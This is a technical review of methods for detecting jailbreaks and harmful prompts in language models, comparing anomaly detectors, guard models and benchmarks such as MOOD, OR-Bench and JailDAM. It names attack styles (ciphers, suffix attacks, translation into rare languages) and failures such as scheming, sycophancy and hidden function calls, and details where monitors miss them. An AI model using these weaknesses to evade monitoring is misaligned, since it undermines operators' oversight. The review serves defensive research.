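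The other test used WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels prompts for both harm and adversarial wording. On the human-labelled part, T3's better version had an AUROC of 0.888 and an FPR@95 of 36.6%. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it had either label, so flagging harmless prompts with adversarial wording counted as correct, though an operator would consider those false alarms.

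### When safe and harmful prompts come from different places

In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from general instruction collections and the harmful ones from a separate benchmark, so a detector can succeed by recognising which source a prompt came from. Offensive and friendly tweets both differ from a request for help with an essay in length, spelling and purpose. The near-perfect result on OffensEval therefore doesn't show that T3 can distinguish offensive tweets from friendly ones.

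The tests on specialised subjects have the same weakness. T3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on harmful prompts about code, but the safe prompts came from the general mix, so a detector that flagged every question about code would also have done well. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge how easy such comparisons can be. Nearly every method they tried did extremely well when they treated mathematics problems as ordinary and texts about cooking or philosophy as unusual.

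The paper also reports that T3, fitted only to English, worked almost equally well on harmful prompts in more than a dozen languages. For this test, it lists safe prompts from only one collection and no matched set of harmless prompts for each language. T3 may therefore have flagged harmful Japanese prompts, for example, partly because they were in Japanese. An operator would need to know how many harmless Japanese prompts it flags.

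Taking both kinds of text from one source removes this shortcut. Ganguly and colleagues tried this with hh-rlhf, which contains pairs of responses that people had ranked. They treated the preferred response in each pair as safe and the other as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance. They point out that the preferred responses also contained toxic material and that the two responses sometimes differed by a single word, so this test may be unreasonably hard.

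OR-Bench is a fairer test because it supplies both the harmful prompts and the sensitive but harmless ones. T3's SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934 and an FPR@95 of 25.2%, while the mixture version had 0.911 and 22.2%. When Ganguly and colleagues added a language model's safety analysis to each prompt before encoding it, the SVM version's AUROC fell to 0.858.

For OR-Bench, however, they fitted T3 to 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts instead of the general mix. The result therefore suggests that an operator with a good collection of sensitive but harmless prompts can fit a detector that accepts most similar ones. A smaller collection might be enough, because T3's AUROC on other tests approached 0.9 with about 1,000 safe prompts. The OR-Bench test does not show how often a detector fitted to general instructions would flag sensitive questions.

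### Reading the response as well

Some prompts are ambiguous on their own. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which could be about violence or about stopping a child process, a program started by another program. The model's response usually makes clear which is meant. It can also reveal the subject of a disguised request, if the model answers in plain words.

PROOD scores the prompt and the response together. It starts with a label such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't, and the protected model answers them all. An encoder turns each prompt and each response into a list of numbers, and PROOD joins the two lists into one, Z. It then fits one bell-shaped distribution, p₊, to the pairs that match the label and another, p₋, to the rest. The score of a new pair is

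Λ = log(p₊(Z)/p₋(Z))

A positive score means that the pair fits the harmful examples better. Modeling how every number in Z varies with every other would require millions of parameters, far too many to estimate from 400 examples, so PROOD keeps only the variance of each number and the covariance between matching numbers in the prompt and the response.

Despite its name, PROOD (prompt-response out-of-distribution detection) is closer to a learned filter than to an anomaly detector, because it needs examples of the harm. It doesn't need examples of jailbreaks, so a new way of disguising a harmful request would still be an unseen attack.

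Tint tested PROOD on AdvBench and harmless instructions from another dataset, and reports an AUROC of 0.979 and a false-positive rate of 2.1% at 95% recall. PROOD's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.934. COOD, a detector that uses only the prompt, scored 0.871. When Tint used COOD's scoring rule within PROOD, apparently on the prompt and response together, the F1 score was 0.922, so most of PROOD's gain over COOD may come from using the response.

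The comparison has problems, though. Tint gives COOD an AUROC of 0.821 and a false-positive rate of 7.8% at 95% recall. These cannot both be right, because a detector with that false-positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.876. Tint also describes the AdvBench requests as obfuscated with junk text, but the original requests are plain, so it is unclear how heavily the prompts in PROOD's test were disguised. As with T3, the safe and harmful prompts came from different collections.

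### Using the model's output probabilities

Before a model writes the first token of a response, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues' detector flags a prompt as a jailbreak if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold. Most harmless questions have an obvious way to begin the answer, so one token gets a high probability. A jailbreak can make both an answer and a refusal likely, which divides the probability between their opening tokens.

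This worked poorly by itself on some models. Against AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable prompts, the AUROC was only 0.16 on Vicuna-7B. The highest probability was usually greater for the jailbreaks than for harmless prompts, the opposite of the pattern the detector relies on. Chen and colleagues then put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before every prompt. This tends to increase the highest probability more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, and it raised the AUROC to 0.79.

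They also adjusted the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. In their example, a model choosing among three tokens gives raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the highest probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. A higher temperature thus lowers the highest probability more for prompts that leave several alternatives open.

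With both changes, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across six models and four groups of attacks. The method added about two seconds to a test that took 394 seconds without a detector. The models were variants of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all much older and weaker than current ones. Output probabilities may behave differently in newer models, and Chen and colleagues report that the method's accuracy varies between models.

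The method doesn't learn a description of harmful text, but Chen and colleagues chose the temperature using training data. They also made a version that learns the added instruction from examples, half of them jailbreaks from AutoDAN and the suffix attack. On the cipher attack, which wasn't in those examples, this version raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93 on Vicuna-7B and from 0.83 to 0.88 on Guanaco-7B. This is direct but limited evidence that it can detect an unseen attack. When an attacker had full access to the model and the detector, the AUROC of the version without a learned instruction fell to 0.48 on Vicuna-7B.

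*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probabilities of the first few response tokens instead of only the first. Like Chen and colleagues' method, it computes them in a single pass through the model.

### When the response comes too late

A detector that uses output probabilities can act before the user sees any text, but it cannot use the content of the answer. A detector that reads the complete response has the most evidence, though the user may already have seen the harmful part if the chatbot displays text as the model writes it.

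PROOD updates its score after every token and stops once the estimated probability that the exchange matches the harmful label goes above 99% or below 1%. If it reaches neither threshold within 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, it classifies the exchange as harmless. A response that begins with general background and gives the dangerous details later could therefore pass.

T3 can keep checking a response as the model generates it. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into software that runs language models and had it score responses every 20 tokens. This increased the total running time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. They don't report how many harmful responses T3 caught during generation. For the speed test, they fitted T3 to 1,000 safe instructions, so it might score harmless responses as unusual because they differ from instructions.

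There is also less reason to expect a harmful response to be unusual. A jailbreak may need strange wording to get past a model's training, but the answer can read like a textbook or a recipe. Attackers can also ask for a disguised answer, as they did when they had Claude replace the names of chemicals. A response does show whether an attempt worked, so Piet and colleagues replay a suspected jailbreak with other harmful requests and use the responses to see whether it works. In live use, an operator can hold back each part of a response until the detector has scored it, but this makes every user wait longer.

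## Detecting anomalies in a model's activations

A detector that uses only text can classify a disguised request only by its wording, but the model's activations may also reveal what the request means. If a model can answer a question written in cipher, its activations must at some point reflect the question's meaning, and a detector can compare them with the activations that ordinary questions produce. To make this comparison, the detector has to reduce thousands of numbers per token to a single score.

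### Distance from ordinary activations

The usual method starts by running harmless prompts through the model. From each prompt it keeps the activations at one layer for one token, often the last, because the last token's activations can draw on the whole prompt. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, x. The method then computes the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. A new prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

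D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the activations vary independently, this amounts to dividing each activation's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, if two activations both average 0 and have variances of 4 and 0.25, their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is then at distance 3/2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 2) is at distance 2/0.5 = 4. The second point is closer to the average in a straight line, but it is farther by this measure because ordinary prompts hardly ever stray that far in its direction.

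The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

With thousands of activations, though, an extreme value in just one can have little effect on the total distance. For 2,500 independent activations, an ordinary prompt's squared distance averages 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 71. An attack that is five standard deviations from the mean on one activation and ordinary on the rest adds only about 24 to that total, well within normal variation. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) demonstrated the problem with simulated data, in which unusual points were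 farther away on average but overlapped heavily with ordinary ones. Its remedy, which applies to training data sorted into classes, compares the distance from the nearest class with the distance from all the data together, so that variation common to every class largely cancels out.

The formula also works best when harmless activations form a single bell-shaped cloud, which they often don't. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that activation vectors varied strongly in size, both between and within classes, and that this made detection worse. It proposed normalising the vectors first.

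### A benchmark with known gaps

Anyone testing a guard model on "new" attacks has to guess what its developer trained it on. Feng and colleagues avoided this by training their own guard models on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is the most direct published test of whether an anomaly detector catches what a learned filter misses.

The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from hh-rlhf. A language model wrote the responses, under instructions to show different degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful they really were. The set leaves out seven kinds of failure, which MOOD uses as tests. One is jailbreaks, and the other six are failures by the assistant, such as writing insecure code or flattering the user extremely.

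To check for leaks, the researchers had a language model compare samples of the data with a description of each failure. It found matches in 98% of the jailbreak test conversations and 2.9% of the guard models' training conversations. The researchers attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the model doing the comparison. The underlying language models had probably been exposed to many of these failures in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge range of text. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn what counts as safe mostly in later training.

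They combined each guard model with two anomaly detectors. One measured perplexity with a language model further trained on the safe conversations. The other measured the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations, taken at the last token of the final hidden layer, from those of safe conversations. The combined score is a weighted sum:

S_combined = S_guard + λ S_anomaly

If λ were 0.1 and the threshold were 8, a conversation with a guard score of 1 would pass at a distance of 60 (total 7) but not at 80 (total 9). An odd conversation can therefore be flagged on less evidence of harm. With both detectors, S_anomaly was the average of their normalised scores.

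Tuning λ on the seven held-out failures could easily have spoiled the test. Feng and colleagues instead took the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22.

### What the anomaly scores added

These are the recall figures for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters:

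| Held-out failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about function calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
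| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Recall improved most on jailbreaks. Together, the two anomaly detectors caught 44% of the jailbreaks that the guard model had missed, even though their training data contained no jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, and every version caught about 91% of these. Over the seven held-out failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

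No version detected insecure code much better than a monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would have. The results on function calls are nearly as bad, so the failed call that an anomaly detector correctly flagged in the researchers' opening example is far from typical. Perplexity helped with sycophancy because flattery fills a whole response with surprising words, whereas a lie about a function call may contain too few to raise the average much.

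The jailbreak result needs some caution too. The attacks come from published collections and include enciphered text and elaborate fictional settings. MOOD has no harmless conversations in the same styles, so some of the recall may reflect the strange format alone. The labels are also imperfect: in the paper's sample jailbreak, the user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, but the assistant only describes the equipment.

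How much the detectors add depends on the threshold. At 0.5% false positives, adding both to the guard model raised the published average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding both raised it from 44.1% to 50.2%, and adding only Mahalanobis distance raised it to 56.3%. An operator could also use the guard model alone and accept 2% false positives, which would give an average recall close to that of the full combination at 1%.

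### Larger and smaller models

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with six models, three from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Recall on jailbreaks varied widely:

| Model | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 42.9% | 36.7% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 51.6% |
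| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 24.2% | 26.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 35.5% | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 50.5% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

An anomaly score helped in every case, but combining Mahalanobis distance with perplexity gained 23.7 points on Gemma 2 9B and only 2.1 on Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the 27B model badly, since they used the same settings for all sizes. That doesn't explain why Mahalanobis distance alone did so much better on that model than the two scores together. The rule for choosing λ may be responsible. If adding perplexity risked lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations, the rule would have given the whole anomaly score very little weight.

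The Qwen results suggest that an anomaly detector can substitute for a larger guard model while using less compute. With both detectors, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of the 32-billion-parameter guard model. Two other approaches did worse. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave no improvement on Gemma 2 9B, because the five made similar judgements. Asking a general instruction-following model how certain it was gave a recall of zero on several of the six models.

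### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD includes one test of harmless but unfamiliar conversations. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from their training data. The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-positive rate to 10.9%. Adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%, while the same monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

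The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector. The false-positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The formula shows how so few examples could matter. Suppose that, along one direction, the activations of 10,000 English conversations have a standard deviation of 0.1, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the average, so their distance is 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the 10,000 raises the standard deviation to about 0.46, which cuts the distance to about 22. The detector has learned only that activations sometimes lie far out in that direction, and nothing about what the conversations contain.

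Any harmful conversation that lies in the same direction also gets a lower score. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the 44.8% does not show how much the correction lowered recall on them. This matters because translating a request into a less common language is a known jailbreak. An operator who adds harmless examples of a language, a cipher or a style of role-play makes the detector less likely to flag attacks that use it.

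### Differences that training erases

A distance can detect only differences that the activations preserve. A guard model learns to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, and training doesn't reward it for distinguishing inputs that differ in other ways. Suppose the training data never required it to notice whether a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, a common security hole. A secure program and an insecure one might then produce activations at the last token so nearly identical that no distance formula could separate them.

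To explain why several of their supposedly unfamiliar test sets look familiar inside the Qwen2.5 32B guard model, Feng and colleagues plotted the model's activations along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell near the same line, while insecure code and the function-call failures lay farther from it.

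They add that Mahalanobis distance helped most with the failures farthest from the line, which is true only in relative terms. On this model, recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22.2 percentage points. Being far from the line was evidently not enough to push most insecure code past the threshold.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) generalize the objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained on labels learns features that distinguish those labels, so a detector that measures distance from the training data in those features can flag familiar inputs and miss new ones. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch between distance and novelty.

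On Gemma 2 9B, the combination with Mahalanobis distance caught 64.7% of jailbreaks using the guard model's last-token activations, but 50.0% using those of the pretrained model, which had no guard training. The pretrained model may keep more distinctions, but most of them have nothing to do with safety and can make the few that do harder to detect. Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens reduced recall to 51.9%. The published comparison uses the held-out failures themselves, so choosing the best option makes the main result slightly optimistic.

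### Would more varied training data do as well?

A production filter is trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's restricted guard models were. Perhaps enough variety would teach it to recognise new kinds without an anomaly detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding the held-out failures to the guard models' training data, except the kind being tested.

They compared two arrangements. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained one guard model on all six extra kinds. Both arrangements benefit equally from any resemblance between failures, so if variety itself improves generalisation, the single model should do better than the six.

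On Gemma 2 9B, the single model had much higher recall than the six models on scheming (81.6% vs. 58.4%) and hidden function calls (40.7% vs. 23.5%), but lower recall on jailbreaks (61.2% vs. 68.6%). Recall on insecure code was 1.9% at best. The six models have an advantage in this comparison because each may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, for a total of up to 6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some new failures but should not be relied on alone.

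Their figures also show that broader training helped more on average than anomaly detection. Across the seven failures, the guard models with six extra kinds of training data caught an average of 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both anomaly detectors. Some of that advantage comes from resemblance between the extra training data and the failures being tested, especially between the two kinds of function-call failure. For jailbreaks, the anomaly detectors did better, with 70.0% caught compared with 61.2% for broader training. A developer can use both methods, but an anomaly detector has fewer attacks left to catch when the filter already handles many kinds.

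### Unusual processing behind an ordinary prompt

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, which a jailbreak may cause even when its wording is ordinary. The Alignment Research Center proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's security cameras will record. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predictions look the same, but the model should reach them differently.

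To test the idea, researchers need a model that behaves in two ways and a record of which way it is behaving. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob's rule for whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere was to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which is right for Tokyo but wrong for New York.

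To build the detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell true statements from false ones. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions without any examples of Bob. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to perfect on most arithmetic and weakest on tasks where the models had barely learned Bob's rule.

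The detector had an easy shortcut, because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names absent from their reference data. Using Mistral 7B, they found that this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except one kind of arithmetic. They then compared many detectors on two models. The average AUROC depended heavily on the task:

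| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On two of the tasks where detection failed for Llama, hemisphere and implication, the model had not properly learned to behave differently for the two characters, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for population and sentiment, but even the best detectors reached only 0.581 on population and 0.741 on sentiment. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from the group behind both studies, calls the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

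More elaborate measurements did not solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the model's answer would change if they replaced each attention head's output with its average, hoping to learn which parts of the model were producing the answer. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An earlier EleutherAI update, *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat plain activations, though scoring whole batches of prompts together helped.

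The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and a measure based on sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.99. Running several detectors on the same activations is therefore unlikely to catch much that one of them would miss. Detectors based on the estimated effects of attention heads were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others did not. Simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results.

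A jailbreak might alter a model's processing much more than a change of character in a simple quiz does, or in quite different ways. Johnston and colleagues warn that performance could drop to chance on realistic tasks. Still, the normal and anomalous prompts in their quizzes looked very similar, and an operator faces the same problem with a fluent jailbreak.

### Following a prompt from layer to layer

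Most of these methods use one layer or score the layers separately. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* presents MTK, a detector that tracks how a prompt's position changes from the first layer to the last. Its developers expect a jailbreak to resemble a harmful request at some layers and a harmless one at others, because it must contain a harmful question and still get the model to answer.

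MTK needs a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. Suppose it used two neighbours instead of ten, and the closest reference prompts were, in order, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmless. The two nearest harmless prompts would rank third and fifth, for an average of 4. If the two closest prompts were both harmless, the average would be 1.5.

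Repeating this at every layer of a 32-layer model gives a list of 32 ranks. Ranks are easier to compare across layers than raw distances, which can be large at one layer and small at the next for reasons unrelated to the prompt. MTK then fits an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, to the lists for harmless prompts. The isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to lists that can be separated from the rest in a few splits.

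In a test with AutoDAN, the jailbreaks' activations were closer to those of harmful prompts in the middle layers, but moved towards those of harmless prompts after about layer 22. The developers tested ten attacks on each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 and was the best of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 comparisons. Even on persuasive paraphrases, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94.

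MTK's recall depended strongly on the threshold. Against the best-known suffix attack, recall was 93% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Even the 93% may not carry over to other set-ups, since Tehabsim and colleagues found near-zero recall for suffix attacks on Llama-3.

Half of the reference bank consists of harmful prompts, which affects how to interpret these results. A persuasive paraphrase may score high because its activations are close to those of undisguised requests on the same subject. That would help detect familiar requests in a new disguise, but it would help less with a new kind of harm, which might have no close neighbours among the 800 harmful prompts.

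The bank also overlaps with the test data, although the paper says they come from different datasets. A third of the bank's harmful prompts come from AdvBench, and the developers built all their test jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, so the bank could contain the plain version of a disguised request. This overlap probably doesn't explain MTK's success. When the bank's harmful prompts came only from AdvBench, AUROC on Llama-2 was between 0.88 and 0.89, depending on the source of the harmless prompts. When the harmful prompts came from an unrelated dataset, it was between 0.82 and 0.93.

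A similar overlap affects the test on harmless prompts that sound harmful. MTK flagged only 2% of them, but the test prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of the 800 harmless prompts in the bank. Giving other detectors OR-Bench examples also reduced their false positives, but usually lowered their recall somewhat.

MTK's performance seems to depend on its settings, although its developers say it is not sensitive to them. In their tests, replacing the isolation forest with another standard detector lowered the average AUROC on three attacks from 0.938 to 0.878 or 0.814, depending on the detector. Shrinking the bank to 200 prompts of each kind lowered the average to 0.838, and enlarging it to 1,600 of each kind lowered it to 0.906. The default settings were the best in each of these comparisons, so the developers may have chosen them after seeing results on the same attacks, which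 an operator facing an unseen attack could not do.

*TrajGuard* (2026) tracks activations from one token of the response to the next. It looks for a sustained drift towards regions associated with harmful text, since a single odd token may mean nothing. It also requires evidence that the content is harmful before it stops a response, so statistically unusual activations alone are not enough.

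## Telling unusual but harmless requests from attacks

The central objection to using anomaly detectors against jailbreaks is that they measure how unfamiliar a request is, while the operator wants to know whether it is harmful. For example, a radiologist might upload a chest X-ray to a chatbot and ask whether one side of the diaphragm is higher than the other. The request is harmless, but a detector fitted to everyday pictures and questions may give it a high score because few other users ask anything like it.

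### Two equally rare requests

Suppose one in 1,000 harmless requests includes an X-ray, and one in 1,000 contains a long string of gibberish, perhaps because someone pasted in a damaged file. Among attacks, one in 2,000 includes an X-ray and one in ten contains gibberish. The two features are equally rare in harmless use, so a detector that models only harmless requests would tend to score them the same. Yet an X-ray halves the odds that a request is an attack, while gibberish multiplies them by 100.

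These two factors, 0.5 and 100, are likelihood ratios:

Λ(x) = p(x | attack) / p(x | harmless)

A detector fitted only to harmless data can estimate the bottom of this fraction but not the top. To use its score as a sign of an attack, an operator has to assume that whatever is rare in harmless use is more common in attacks. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish, but not for X-rays or for the harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD, nearly all of which the Mahalanobis detector flagged.

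### JailDAM and the medical images

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present *JailDAM*, a detector for models that accept both images and text. They trained it without harmful requests but gave it descriptions of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o read content policies and wrote 40 short concepts for each category of harm, such as "biometric leaks" and "phishing attempts" for privacy. The CLIP encoder turns each concept, and the image and text of each new request, into a list of numbers. JailDAM then measures how similar the request is to every concept and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1.

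The shares go to an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Nian and colleagues trained it only on harmless requests, so it should rebuild the pattern of shares typical of such requests well and other patterns badly. The rebuilding error is the anomaly score. A high score means the pattern is unusual, but not necessarily that the request is close to a harmful concept, since the shares add up to 1 even for an image that resembles none of the concepts.

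JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.955 across three collections of image-based jailbreaks, compared with 0.851 for the next best detector. All the harmless test items came from one dataset, MM-Vet, a general collection of questions about images. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that this made the test too easy. They fitted a plain Mahalanobis detector to the activations of LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, using 414 harmless MM-Vet items and no attacks. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.994.

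They then trained JailDAM on MM-Vet and tested it twice. The second test added two kinds of harmless data that were not in the training data: questions about medical images, much like the radiologist's, and ordinary instructions without images.

| Harmless test data | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text instructions | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

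Precision would have fallen somewhat just because the second test had more harmless items to flag. But AUROC doesn't depend on the number of harmless items, and it fell by about 0.21. The average error was 0.099 for MM-Vet items, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical questions. On average, JailDAM would therefore have scored the medical questions as slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

The text instructions were also new to the detector, but they had lower errors than the medical questions. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' simplicity. So the error does not reliably measure even unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues give a starker example from image recognition, in which they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance of its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the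 training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

### Adding known attacks to the comparison

Hua and colleagues' remedy, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), estimates both halves of the likelihood ratio. It needs malicious examples as well as harmless ones.

RCS reads the protected model's activations at the last token of the prompt. To choose a layer, the researchers used 100 pairs of similar questions, with one harmless and one malicious question in each pair. In one pair, the harmless question is about how to "snipe" the best deals on a shopping site, and the malicious one is about how to snipe a person there. Layers in the middle of the model separated these pairs best. A small network then reduces the 4,096 activations at the chosen layer to 256 numbers. It is trained to keep examples from the same dataset close together and to push the average harmless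 example away from the average malicious one.

The Mahalanobis version of RCS describes each training dataset as a bell-shaped cloud and computes

s(x) = min D(x, harmless dataset) − min D(x, malicious dataset)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance and each minimum selects the nearest dataset of that type. Suppose the radiologist's question is at distance 9 from the nearest harmless dataset and 14 from the nearest malicious one. Its score is −5. A jailbreak at distances 9 and 4 scores 5. A detector that used only the harmless data would give both requests a score of 9. The other version of RCS makes the same kind of comparison with the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest malicious one.

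Hua and colleagues justify the subtraction with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This result in statistics says that, for any permitted false-positive rate, flagging the requests with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible recall. For two bell-shaped clouds, with Σₕ and Σₘ as the covariance matrices of the harmless and malicious data, the logarithm of the ratio is

log Λ = ½(Dₕ² − Dₘ²) + ½ log(|Σₕ| / |Σₘ|)

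RCS leaves out the last term, which corrects for the sizes of the clouds, and subtracts the distances without squaring them. The score is better understood as a sensible approximation of the true ratio. It does not always rise and fall with that ratio, although Hua and colleagues say it does. For example, a request at distances 3 and 1 has an RCS score of 2, and one at distances 10 and 8.5 has a score of 1.5. Squaring the distances before subtracting gives 8 and 27.75, which reverses the order.

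The lemma's guarantee of the best recall also applies only to attacks that follow the distribution in the formula, which RCS estimates from known attacks. A new attack far from all of them can score as low as the radiologist's question, for the same reason.

The network that reduces the activations also depends on known attacks. Without it, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis version fell from 0.986 to 0.950 on LLaVA, and from 0.950 to 0.810 on another model, InternVL3. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in image recognition, where keeping only the directions that best revealed a particular set of outliers raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But those directions made detection worse on other sets of outliers. Directions chosen using known jailbreaks could likewise work poorly on new ones.

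### A good ranking and a poor threshold

To test RCS on unfamiliar data, Hua and colleagues trained it on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious examples and took most of the test data from other sources. Both sets included attacks from the JailbreakV-28K collection, but of different types. The type held out for testing, FigStep, puts the harmful request into an image as written text. The test also included 200 attacks that use specially altered images, 250 harmless XSTest questions that sound harmful, and 200 harmful XSTest questions that contain no jailbreak.

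The table shows results for the best-performing layers, with RCS figures averaged over 20 training runs. Qwen2.5-VL is another open image-and-text model.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for malicious data | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours, LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
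| RCS, Mahalanobis, LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The method in the second row gives the clearest evidence for the contrastive idea because it keeps JailDAM's design and adds only a comparison with malicious data. The comparison was meant to reduce false alarms, but at the chosen thresholds it mostly raised recall and hardly changed the false-positive rate.

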